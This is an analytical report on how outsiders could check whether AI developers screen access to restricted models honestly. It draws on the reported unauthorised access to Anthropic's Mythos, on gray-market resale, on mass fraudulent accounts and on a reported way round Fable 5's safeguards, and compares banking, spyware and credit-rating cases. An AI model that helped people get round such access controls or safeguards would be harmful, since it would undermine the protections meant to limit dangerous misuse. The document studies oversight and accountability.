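The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports, citing Bloomberg, that a few members of a private online group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, despite Anthropic's restrictions on access. One member worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

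Bloomberg published the story on 21 April 2026. Anthropic confirmed a day later that it was investigating, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The reported access came through an outside vendor's systems, and Anthropic had found no sign that it went further. PYMNTS's *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) adds that Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. A working model is much harder to fake than a screenshot.

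The incident disproves the claim that only organisations Anthropic had selected could use Mythos. It reveals little about how Anthropic selected them, because the group never applied for access.

It also provides no evidence of a commercial motive. Nobody has reported that the group paid Anthropic anything, and the leak embarrassed the company just after it had described the model as too dangerous for general release. Revenue overrides risk only when someone at the developer knows about the risk and accepts it for the income. Most known failures don't fit that description. An impostor with a convincing false identity gets a low risk score, so even a developer that ignored revenue would let the impostor in.

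### Resale

In August 2026 researchers at Okta, an identity security company, described more than half a dozen services that advertised illicit access to AI models. One of them, Poison Claude, charged 5% to 15% of the official price, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). A configuration error exposed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta estimated that a similar service had nearly 970 users.

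The numbers are small, and the Claude models on offer were ones Anthropic sells to ordinary customers. Okta's findings therefore point to gaps in ordinary sign-up checks and do not show that anyone resold Mythos.

The trade in China seems to be much larger, though the evidence for its size is thin. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported that six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to Claude, citing one occupant of the building. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, also describes about six such tenants and links to The Information's article. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* took the figure from a South Korean newspaper, which had cited The Information. All three articles seem to rely on the same occupant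 for the count, rather than on separate investigations.

Counts of the infrastructure are also hard to use. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives one figure in its headline and another, "over 10,800", in its summary, and neither is a count of customers.

Many resellers may not have the models they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models on each of three popular services by sending chosen prompts and comparing the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of model and service, 11 failed this identity check and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through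 the unofficial ones.

A reseller's advertisement is therefore weak evidence that a developer's screening failed. Passing such a test is better evidence, and an outsider can obtain it without the developer's help. But the test shows only a probable match, and Zhang and colleagues did not test Claude. A reseller that passes once may also supply a different model later.

A large amount of resale doesn't necessarily indicate weak screening, because stricter screening may also increase resale. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* reports that Anthropic responded to the trade by expanding identity verification, adding biometric checks for some users and restricting access from unsupported regions. Some researchers and developers argue that these measures helped the market grow, because people who cannot open an account themselves turn to a reseller.

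Outsiders could learn more about a developer's motives from resale if they could see how it treats different resellers. A reseller that uses promotional credit costs the developer money, so a developer that cared only about profit would close its accounts as readily as one that cared about misuse. But some resellers reportedly hold enterprise agreements with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, and these may bring in real income. If a developer closed promotional-credit accounts within days but left enterprise accounts open for months after similar warnings, that would suggest that revenue mattered. To check this, outsiders would need the dates of the warnings and closures, which are in the developer's files.

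### Fraudulent accounts and bans

Developers disclose some failures themselves. In early 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using Claude's output to improve their own models. DT Next reported that the accusation involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. A busy programmer might have that many, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary individually.

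OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, lists the same accusation. Its machine-written summary restates Anthropic's allegation, so it is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic and OpenAI also published accounts of misuse in 2025. Anthropic reported in August that a criminal had used its coding agent to extort at least 17 organisations, and in November that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the agent against about 30 targets. OpenAI said in October that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024. The companies banned the accounts they linked to these operations.

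Developers deserve credit for publishing misuse cases, which are embarrassing and which outsiders would often never discover. But developers choose which cases to publish. Cases involving foreign spies and criminals make the company look like a victim that fought back, whereas a case involving a large, well-known customer would raise questions about who had approved that customer. The absence of such customers from the reports could mean that they rarely misuse models or that developers deal with them privately.

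Counts of bans are even harder to interpret. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts in three months. That is 2% of its accounts if it has 50,000, and 0.02% if it has five million. Knowing the total isn't enough, because the number of bans also depends on how much misuse the developer detects:

bans = accounts that misuse the model × share of them that monitoring catches

Assuming no accounts were banned by mistake, 1,000 bans could mean that 1,000 accounts misused the model and monitoring caught them all, or that 20,000 did and monitoring caught 5%. A rise in bans could come from worse screening, better monitoring or more customers.

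To learn about screening, an outsider would need to know how many people applied, how many the developer refused, and how many customers who passed each level of checks it later banned. Within a trusted access programme, bans per 1,000 approved members, broken down by how much members spend, would be especially useful. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its figures in that form.

### An experiment on shell companies

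In a test purchase, a researcher or inspector applies as a customer to see whether a seller's screening works as described. This avoids the problem of not knowing the total number of applications, because the tester knows how many there were and how risky each one looked.

The largest test of this kind concerned shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide who owns money. International standards call for authorities to be able to find a company's real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that form companies collect proof of identity from their customers. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to form a company, asked what documents they would need, and said they valued confidentiality.

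The researchers randomly assigned each firm a version of the email. The ordinary version came from someone in a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. Other versions made the customer look like a risk for corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the rules, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Because the assignment was random, any difference in the replies too large to be chance must come from the wording.

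The table gives the results outside the main American sample.

| What the firm did | Ordinary customer (1,118 emails) | Offer to pay extra (381) | Corruption risk (429) | Terrorism risk (425) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for no identity documents | 8.7% | 6.0% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Asked for some, but not certified copies | 16.5% | 17.6% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Asked for certified copies, as the rules require | 18.9% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
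| Refused | 11.1% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Did not reply | 44.9% | 49.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |

Across the experiment, 48% of the replies contained no request for proper identification, and 22% contained no request for any identification. In the separate American sample, only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents. Despite their reputation, firms in tax havens followed the rules much more often than firms in rich countries, so a seller's public image was a poor guide to what its staff did.

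The offer to pay extra is the experiment's closest equivalent to a revenue override. It reduced the share of firms that asked for certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) also concludes that such offers reduced compliance.

The effect is less clear than the working paper's summary suggests when it says the rate fell "precipitously". Firms were no more likely to waive identity documents when the customer offered to pay extra. The biggest change was in the share of firms that did not reply, which rose by five percentage points. Some careful firms may have ignored the offer because it looked suspicious. Among firms that did reply, the share asking for certified documents fell from 34% to 28%, a difference that could easily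 be due to chance. Individual replies are more striking. For example, one firm offered an anonymous company "for an extra $25" to a customer who looked like a terrorist financing risk.

Repeating such a test can show whether screening improves. Findley (2022) describes a second round in 2020 and 2021, which brought the total to more than 12,000 emails and let the researchers check whether new laws had changed firms' behavior. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues used data from 1,639 of the firms and also found that those in rich countries complied less.

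### A test of DNA suppliers

In a smaller 2024 test involving a more dangerous product, the biologist Kevin Esvelt's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that 36 of the suppliers shipped them. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments.

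Of the 13 suppliers that belonged to an industry group for DNA synthesis firms, 12 shipped the order, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Knowing that a firm belonged to a group that supports screening would therefore have been almost no help in predicting whether it would catch this customer.

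The test does not show why the suppliers failed. Every order was risky and none offered more money than another, so the test could not measure whether revenue affected the suppliers' decisions. Esvelt's explanation was that suppliers have nobody to tell them which researchers are legitimate, not that they are greedy. He said they do not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised buyers, and that their industry group had asked Congress to regulate its members.

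### A matched test for AI access

To learn whether revenue affects access to AI models, testers would need pairs of applicants that differ only in how much they seem likely to spend. Both applicants in a pair might be two-year-old security firms of the same size, with similar websites, credentials and plans. One would mention a budget of $2,000 a month and the other $200,000.

Testers can miss the effect of revenue on screening if they choose applicants with the wrong level of risk. Of the two imaginary developers in the previous section, one has a fixed risk limit of 5 and the other has a limit that rises from 2 to 7 with expected revenue. If two applicants both have a risk score of 4 but have revenue scores of 1 and 9, the first developer accepts both. The second refuses the low-revenue applicant, for whom its limit is 2.5, and accepts the high-revenue one, for whom its limit is 6.5. Both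 developers would accept everyone at a risk score of 2 and refuse everyone at 8, so testers who used only very low-risor very high-risk applicants couldn't tell the two developers apart.

Only pairs that the developer splits, accepting one applicant and refusing the other, help show whether spending matters. If it didn't, each split would be equally likely to favour either applicant. Five splits would then all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 5%, so they need at least six splits. If the developer splits one pair in ten, getting six takes about 60 pairs, or 120 applications, and even then every split must favour the big spender.

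Testers would have to invent many believable companies. Findley and his co-authors could spread their emails across thousands of firms, but only a few AI developers run trusted access programmes, and their reviewers might notice a run of similar applications. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. Anthropic's Red Team Access requires credentials that take months or years to earn, so a test with invented firms could probably reach only the lower tiers. OpenAI tells refused Daybreak applicants almost nothing about the reason, so testers would learn little beyond whether they were accepted.

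The law is a bigger obstacle. *Global Shell Games* asked for offers but bought no companies and signed nothing, because signing legal documents in a false name would have been a crime. But an applicant for AI access has to accept terms and guarantee that their answers are true almost at once, and often has to show a government ID. Using a forged document or someone else's identity is a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose.

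The law is less clear on false answers from a real person. In 2020 a federal court in Washington considered the case of academics who wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test for discrimination. It held that merely breaking a website's terms of service would not be a crime under the main US anti-hacking law. That ruling does not bind other courts, and it doesn't stop a developer from closing the testers' accounts or suing them for breach of contract.

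Testers would need a safe harbour, a promise that nobody will punish them if they follow agreed rules. In 2024, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre asked AI developers for one that would protect good-faith testing of models. A safe harbour for testing screening would also have to permit false applications, and the company that checks IDs would have to agree to it too. In return, testers could promise to close each account as soon as the developer approved it and never to send a harmful request.

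Tests of screening by DNA suppliers are a possible model. EBRC, a research consortium for engineering biology, planned a series for 2024 and 2025 using customers with different attributes and orders with different levels of risk. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes designing the tests with advice from suppliers, law enforcement and national security agencies. Suppliers that help plan a test know it is coming, which makes it less realistic. An AI developer could reduce this problem by having a few senior people agree to the test without telling reviewers or sales staff when it will happen.

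Another design would need no false identities or false statements. Testers could recruit security firms that already planned to apply and had real budgets, then decide at random which of them mentioned the budget on the form. This works only where the form doesn't ask about spending and the firm isn't already a customer whose bills the developer can look up. Recruiting enough firms could take years.

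Even a successful test would have limits. If the big spenders did better, it might be because reviewers took a large budget as a sign that the firm was genuine and gave it a lower risk score, not because someone in sales overruled the score. Researchers also couldn't pose as a customer worth $100 million a year, and the temptation to make an exception is greatest for customers of that size. The test would miss partners that the developer invites, such as the first members of Project Glasswing, because they never fill in a form.

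### Whistleblowers

An employee may know things that no test can reveal. Someone on the review team could describe a case where staff rated a customer too risky and a manager approved the customer after a call from sales, even if nobody wrote that down. But one person sees only some of the cases and may misunderstand them or hold a grudge. A whistleblower who brings the risk assessment and the email overruling it is much more convincing than one who reports a general impression.

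California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

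This law would probably protect a biosecurity reviewer who saw the company approve a customer with suspected links to a weapons programme. It might not protect an account manager who saw a big customer skip its identity check, because its definitions could exclude both the job and the danger. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. It also protects contractors and, in limited circumstances, people who go public.

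These laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts or grave dangers, and accepting a risky customer for the money is not generally illegal. But if a company misleads investors about it, employees can report that to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop them. For example, an employee might have a case to report if a developer told investors that it vetted every customer for risk while staff knew that large accounts were exempt, provided that the exemption would matter to an investor.

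Contracts can still deter people from speaking out. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after it became public. A 2016 US law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it does not protect people who give a customer's file to a newspaper.

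### Court disclosure

In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. This lets a court obtain the records outsiders most need, including drafts and internal messages that a company would not publish. Prosecutors have used such powers to show how banks treated profitable customers.

Courts have obtained a lot of material from AI developers on other subjects. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public internal emails about the company's structure and control. In late 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat records with identifying details removed. The records were available to the newspaper's lawyers but not to the public. Courts would probably restrict access to customer files in a similar way, because they contain personal data, prices and security information.

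Someone also has to bring a case in which the developer's choice of customers matters. A refused applicant has little basis to sue when the developer's terms give it wide discretion. A competitor might have a stronger claim if it alleged that the developer denied it access to protect the developer's own sales, and the victim of a cyberattack might claim that the developer carelessly approved the attacker. Either claim could force the developer to disclose how staff made the decision, but many such cases settle first, and the documents then stay private.

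The information outsiders can get from a court case depends largely on its subject. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave the court an estimate of its lost revenue because it had to prove harm, but it didn't have to explain how it chooses between two commercial applicants.

### Journalists' sources

Much of what the public knows about individual partner decisions comes from people who spoke to reporters. The best example is SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, which joined Project Glasswing in June 2026. Soon afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to sources in WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which summarised WIRED's findings, gave the reason as alleged ties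 to China. SK Telecom said in The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* that there was no basis for linking it to China.

SK Telecom also invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, when the two companies formed a commercial partnership to develop a model for the telecommunications industry. An investor got access, and the government then objected on security grounds, which is roughly what an outsider would expect to see if commercial ties had overridden concerns about risk.

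It is also what an outsider might see if they hadn't. An attack on a country's largest mobile network could affect tens of millions of people, so SK Telecom was an obvious candidate under Anthropic's stated criterion. Samsung Electronics and South Korea's internet security agency also joined Glasswing, so Anthropic did not choose only its investor. The government may have had secret information or been wrong. Anthropic also complied immediately, although WIRED's sources said that officials had not threatened export controls by then. The investment is a good reason to ask for the risk assessment from before June, but it is not a substitute for one.

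Anonymous sources can also explain a decision differently from the official account. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cited one person who said that the June export controls were partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group it was or how it had gained access. The official account centred on Amazon's discovery of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Both explanations could be true, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

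Documents are stronger evidence, but they may contain only the conclusion. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts how the letter that restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5 became public through Semafor. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Reddie quotes no explanation of what the safeguards were or why the listed organisations qualified. A public records request might not help, because US export control law exempts most licensing information from disclosure.

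Most US states give journalists some right to protect confidential sources, but no general federal statute does. The source usually has less protection than the reporter. An employee who gives a customer's file to a newspaper can lose their job and face a lawsuit, and often so few employees know the details of a disputed approval that the company can identify the source.

The most direct public accusation that Anthropic put business before safety came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. He wrote in June that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" by refusing to fix the problem with Fable 5. Sacks was defending the government's decision to restrict the model, and outside experts partly supported Anthropic's technical argument that the problem was minor. His accusation also concerned the release of a model to everyone, not the approval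 of a particular customer. He produced no record of Anthropic weighing lost sales against the danger.

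## What do other industries show about sellers who vet their own customers?

Sellers in other industries also earn money from customers they are supposed to refuse. The test purchases of shell companies and DNA showed that such sellers often skip checks, but provided little evidence of why. Banking and credit rating provide better evidence of motive, because prosecutors read a bank's internal messages and economists compared thousands of ratings with the amount of business each client brought. The spyware company NSO Group is a closer comparison for AI developers, because outsiders have seen its published account of its vetting and some of the harm its customers did, but few of its files.

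### How authorities check banks

US banks must run programmes against money laundering, which disguises the source of criminal money. The law requires written controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent audits and customer due diligence. Due diligence combines know-your-customer checks with continued monitoring for activity that does not fit the customer's stated plans. If a grocer who expects to deposit $20,000 a month deposits $2 million instead, the bank should investigate, even if the grocer's identity documents are genuine.

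The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2024), the charging document against TD Bank, explains that large banks rely on software to spot possibly suspicious activity. The software compares transactions with a set of rules, called scenarios, and raises an alert when one matches. An analyst then decides whether the activity is suspicious. If it is, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000 and name the person who carried them out. The law forbids banks from telling customers about suspicious-activity reports, so outsiders cannot use them to judge how well a particular bank screens.

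The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its examiners can look at customer files, alerts and audit reports and order a bank to fix any problems they find. They keep most of their findings confidential.

After a serious offence, a bank may also have to accept an independent monitor. Courts appoint some monitors, but TD agreed to hire one for three years as part of its plea deal. Under the terms attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, the monitor can see any relevant records and question any relevant staff, although the bank can withhold legally privileged material. If the monitor finds that staff have probably applied customer checks selectively, it must tell prosecutors immediately, and it can do so without telling the bank if senior managers are involved. Its reports normally stay private, so the public has to trust prosecutors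 to act on what they learn about the bank's screening.

### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate cash reports and run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme. For almost a decade, its executives had expected each department's budget to stay the same from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In a 2019 email, the programme's most senior executive mentioned the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance.

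Because of decisions dating back to at least 2008, TD's software ignored most types of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left 92% of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, unchecked. From 2014 to late 2022, the bank added no new scenarios and removed at least nine. Banks are also supposed to test whether their scenarios miss suspicious activity by sampling activity just below the alert threshold. From 2018 to 2022, TD did this for only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

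Three money-laundering networks moved about $671 million through the bank. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, who deposited huge amounts of cash in other people's accounts and gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. When one branch employee asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Branch staff sent warnings, but the understaffed team that received them told several branches to stop reporting the same customers. Some employees took this to mean the bank accepted the risk.

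The bank also knew by 2019 that criminals were depositing money in the United States and withdrawing it from cash machines in Colombia. Its analysts recommended changes, such as tighter rules for opening accounts, but managers dropped the proposals because the changes would have required more staff and might have harmed the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

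TD would have passed a check of whether it had a policy. It had a qualified compliance officer and written procedures, including a limit of 15 debit cards per business account, yet one network obtained as many as 46 cards for a single account. An auditor who only counted the bank's decisions to drop customers would also have thought it was much better protected than it was. Closing an account took nearly four months on average, and customers the bank had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion through their accounts in the meantime.

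TD's executives saved money by weakening the checks on all customers. Prosecutors did not accuse them of making an exception for Sze to keep his fees. An AI developer could weaken its checks in the same way by giving three reviewers 10,000 applications to assess. Even if the reviewers never learned what an applicant would pay, they would approve dangerous customers because they had no time to investigate them. To detect this, an auditor would need to know about staffing, backlogs and rejected budget requests as well as individual decisions.

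### How the evidence came out

Regulators had known for years that TD's controls were weak. The OCC and FinCEN fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013, and in 2015 the OCC told it to monitor high-risk customers more closely. Managers assured examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that they were developing new monitoring scenarios for these customers, but the bank never introduced them. In 2021 managers told the OCC that TD was monitoring Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals. This was literally true, but its two Zelle scenarios were nearly useless. They looked for deposits above $10,000 or transfers above $9,000 within five days, although customers could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days.

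Examiners could find weak controls, but much of the evidence about why they were weak was in emails, chat messages and employees' memories. TD did not report its own conduct. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), TD cooperated only after it learned of the investigation. It then handed over evidence in response to subpoenas and informal requests, made witnesses available and reviewed hundreds of hours of surveillance video. It did not tell prosecutors about the gap that had left trillions of dollars unmonitored, but they still reduced its fine by 20% for cooperating.

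The bank admitted the facts and agreed that the government could have proved them beyond reasonable doubt, so the case is unusually strong evidence that cost pressure weakened a company's screening. The case does not show how common the problem is, because prosecutors concentrate on the worst cases.

TD agreed to pay $3.1 billion to the Justice Department and its regulators, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). The OCC also capped the bank's US assets. Financial Services Perspectives (2024) suggested the cap might eventually hurt TD's share price more than the penalties. Under the plea deal, TD must also keep its compliance staff independent of the business they check, deny bonuses to employees who fail compliance requirements, and try to recover pay from those responsible for violations.

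### When checks cost more than a customer is worth

Critics often object that strict rules lead banks to drop legitimate small clients, which is known as de-risking. Money-transfer shops, charities working in war zones and small foreign banks are especially likely to lose their accounts. Suppose a bank earns $3,000 a year from a money-transfer shop but must spend $5,000 a year on extra checks. It loses money even if the owner is honest. A company that poses the same risk but brings in $300,000 a year is worth checking.

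The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to de-risk, and that profitability depended partly on compliance costs. A bank can therefore cite risk when it refuses a customer, even if the real reason is that the customer is too small to be worth investigating. An AI developer might likewise cite risk when it refuses an independent security researcher who needs two hours of manual review and would spend $50 a month.

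This is a good argument against putting every customer through the same expensive checks, but a weaker one against checks that get stricter as the danger rises. It does not excuse TD, which applied the same scenarios to high-risk customers as to everyone else. Regulators can also reduce the harm by reviewing refusals of small, low-risk customers as well as approvals of dangerous ones.

### NSO Group

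NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that governments use to collect data from a target's phone. It had 60 customers in 40 countries when it published its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021*. NSO said it assessed the human rights risks of each sale and refused to sell cyber intelligence products to more than 55 countries. Some of its exports also needed a licence from Israel's defence ministry, which first did its own analysis of the customer.

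The company reported turning down more than $300 million in sales opportunities because of its human rights reviews. It rejected about 15% of potential new opportunities for its Pegasus spyware between May 2020 and April 2021, according to the report as quoted by The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published comparable figures for their trusted access programmes.

These figures are hard to interpret, however. The $300 million is the value of sales that might have happened, and NSO can inflate it by counting unlikely deals or assuming high prices. A 15% refusal rate also doesn't show whether the other 85% should have been refused, since a careful company with mostly safe applicants and a careless one with mostly dangerous applicants could both report the same rate.

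Less than three weeks after NSO published its report, news organisations and security researchers revealed that someone had used NSO's technology against dozens of phones belonging to journalists, human rights activists, businesspeople and others, as The Daily Beast's *Spyware Firm's Claims That It Can't Target Americans Don't Add Up* recounted. NSO disputed the findings. The researchers had found traces of the spyware by examining the phones, without needing the company's files. Such traces can show that vetting failed to prevent misuse, but not whether NSO ignored a warning to win a contract or believed a customer that lied.

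NSO may often not know whether its customers misuse Pegasus. The company said it could not see how customers used Pegasus unless they gave it access, which their contracts required during an investigation of suspected misuse. It also said that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the instances in which customers had used Pegasus over three years. But people whose phones have been secretly hacked rarely know to report it, so the true rate of misuse could be far higher.

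Before NSO Group released its transparency report, Amnesty International (2021) questioned whether the company's promised audits would be independent and argued that it could publish details of its vetting. After the release, Amnesty wrote in *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"* that the report read "more like a sales brochure" and did not disclose all the legal challenges NSO faced.

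One of those challenges was a lawsuit that WhatsApp filed in California in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. In December 2024 the judge found NSO liable for violating computer-crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. She also sanctioned NSO for failing to hand over Pegasus's source code as ordered. In May 2025 a jury awarded about $168 million in damages. The judge later cut that to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. NSO appealed.

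WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO was about breaking into phones through WhatsApp's servers, so the court did not rule on whether NSO had vetted its customers properly. But the lawsuit forced NSO to disclose information that outsiders had been unable to get. NSO had publicly stressed that its customers, not the company, operated Pegasus, but WhatsApp's lawyers cited testimony from NSO employees to argue that a customer only entered a phone number and NSO's system handled every other step. Unsealed filings also showed that NSO had cut off 10 customers for abuse, which supports its claim that it sometimes gave up business.

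NSO's figures might be accurate, but the company has a commercial reason to publicise its refusals and to want US officials to believe them. The US government put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, and the company spent $1.5 million in one year on lobbying focused on reversing this, according to The Intercept (2023). A US law firm distributed NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) for the company and filed it with the Justice Department, as US law requires of foreign lobbying material.

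NSO has also changed what it discloses. It reported suspending or terminating six government customers in 2022 and 2023, which cost it $57 million in revenue, and rejecting more than $20 million of new business in 2024. Its next report left out such figures, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*, a TechCrunch article from January 2026. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can stop publishing figures that become inconvenient. The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking* reported that civil society groups accused spyware makers of using diplomatic talks on commercial hacking to improve their reputations.

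Israel's licensing did not solve the problem either. Officials could block NSO's sales, but the New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had also used Pegasus licences to win diplomatic support.

### Who pays for a credit rating?

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. Now the company selling the debt pays, and the agency typically earns its full fee only if it publishes the rating. A company that dislikes a proposed rating can go to a competing agency. Rating agencies therefore face a conflict similar to that of sellers who vet their own customers, because an honest assessment of risk can lose them a customer, though they don't decide who may buy a dangerous product.

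*Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) tested whether credit rating agencies gave better ratings to structured debt from issuers that brought them more business. To create structured debt, a bank pools loans, such as mortgages, and sells the right to the repayments in slices called tranches. Investors in the safest tranche are paid first and take losses last. The main sample contained 672 deals by 157 issuers between 1999 and 2011. Several agencies could rate the same deal, so the sample had 1,404 deal-agency pairs.

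They began by turning the letter grades into numbers. For each grade, they estimated how much extra interest investors typically demanded compared with AAA, the top grade. For BBB this was about 78 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). They then averaged the tranches in each deal according to size. For example, a deal that is 90% AAA and 10% BBB scores

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 78 = 7.8 basis points

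A lower score means better ratings, and the average was about 10. The study measured an issuer's importance to an agency by adding up the structured debt that the agency rated for it from six months before the deal to six months after. This total was a proxy, because the researchers could not see the actual fees.

Large issuers might get better ratings because they have better loans or more experience, so Efing and Hau compared how different agencies rated the same issuer. Bank of America, for instance, gave S&P $157 billion of debt to rate and Fitch $89 billion. Both agencies should have rated it well if it was just a good issuer. If S&P was more generous than Fitch, and agencies generally favoured the issuers that gave them the most business, that would suggest a conflict of interest. Efing and Hau also adjusted for differences between deals, including guarantees, cash reserves and the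 share of loans at least 90 days late about nine months after the deal.

Their main result can be written as

log(deal score) = −0.285 × log(shared business) + adjustments

The negative number means that more business was associated with better ratings. Efing and Hau estimated that a roughly fourfold increase in shared business (one standard deviation on a log scale) improved the score by 41%, or about 4 basis points for an average deal. The 41% figure is an approximation that overstates large changes, and the exact conversion gives about 34%. On a $2 billion deal, 4 basis points would save the issuer about $800,000 a year in interest if investors trusted the ratings.

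The effect appeared at all three agencies. It was larger for complicated deals, whose risks are harder for outsiders to judge, and during the 2004 to 2006 credit boom. In a simpler comparison, Efing and Hau looked at the 10% of issuers that gave each agency the most business. When a smaller share of a deal is rated below AAA, AAA investors have less protection against losses.

| Agency | Share of deal below AAA, all issuers | Share of deal below AAA, top 10% | Late loans, all issuers | Late loans, top 10% |
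|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 33.1% | 26.1% | 1.24% | 1.44% |
| S&P | 35.0% | 28.2% | 1.60% | 1.90% |
| Fitch | 24.2% | 19.9% | 1.58% | 1.92% |

The rating agencies gave their biggest clients AAA ratings for a larger share of each deal, even though more of those clients' loans were late. The data on late loans come from a smaller set of deals, and late payments don't always become losses. But if the agencies had rated these clients more favourably only because their loans were safer, fewer of those loans should have been late.

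The study does not prove that anyone at an agency deliberately favoured a client. An issuer might give more business to whichever agency already rates its kind of debt most generously, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, the issuer's power to choose its rater makes the ratings less reliable. A related study of Moody's, discussed in Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, found that structured products earned the agency the most revenue from 2000 to 2008 and had unusually high default rates for their ratings. Those default rates could also have been high because structured products were harder to rate.

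Efing and Hau cite a lawsuit in which the US government accused S&P of inflating ratings to protect its business with issuers. The complaint quoted a 2004 internal memo that gave staff who managed client relationships a role in discussing the rating criteria. S&P settled the lawsuit in 2015 without admitting to breaking the law. Staff with such a role can influence ratings even if analysts apply the criteria honestly. Account managers at an AI developer could influence customer screening in the same way if they helped discuss the screening criteria.

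### What carries over to AI?

AI developers would be easier to check in some ways than sellers in these industries were. Developers know what each customer pays, so an auditor would not have to estimate it from the volume of business, as Efing and Hau did. Developers that host their models can also monitor how most customers use them, except those exempt from data retention, whereas NSO depended on customers to grant it access.

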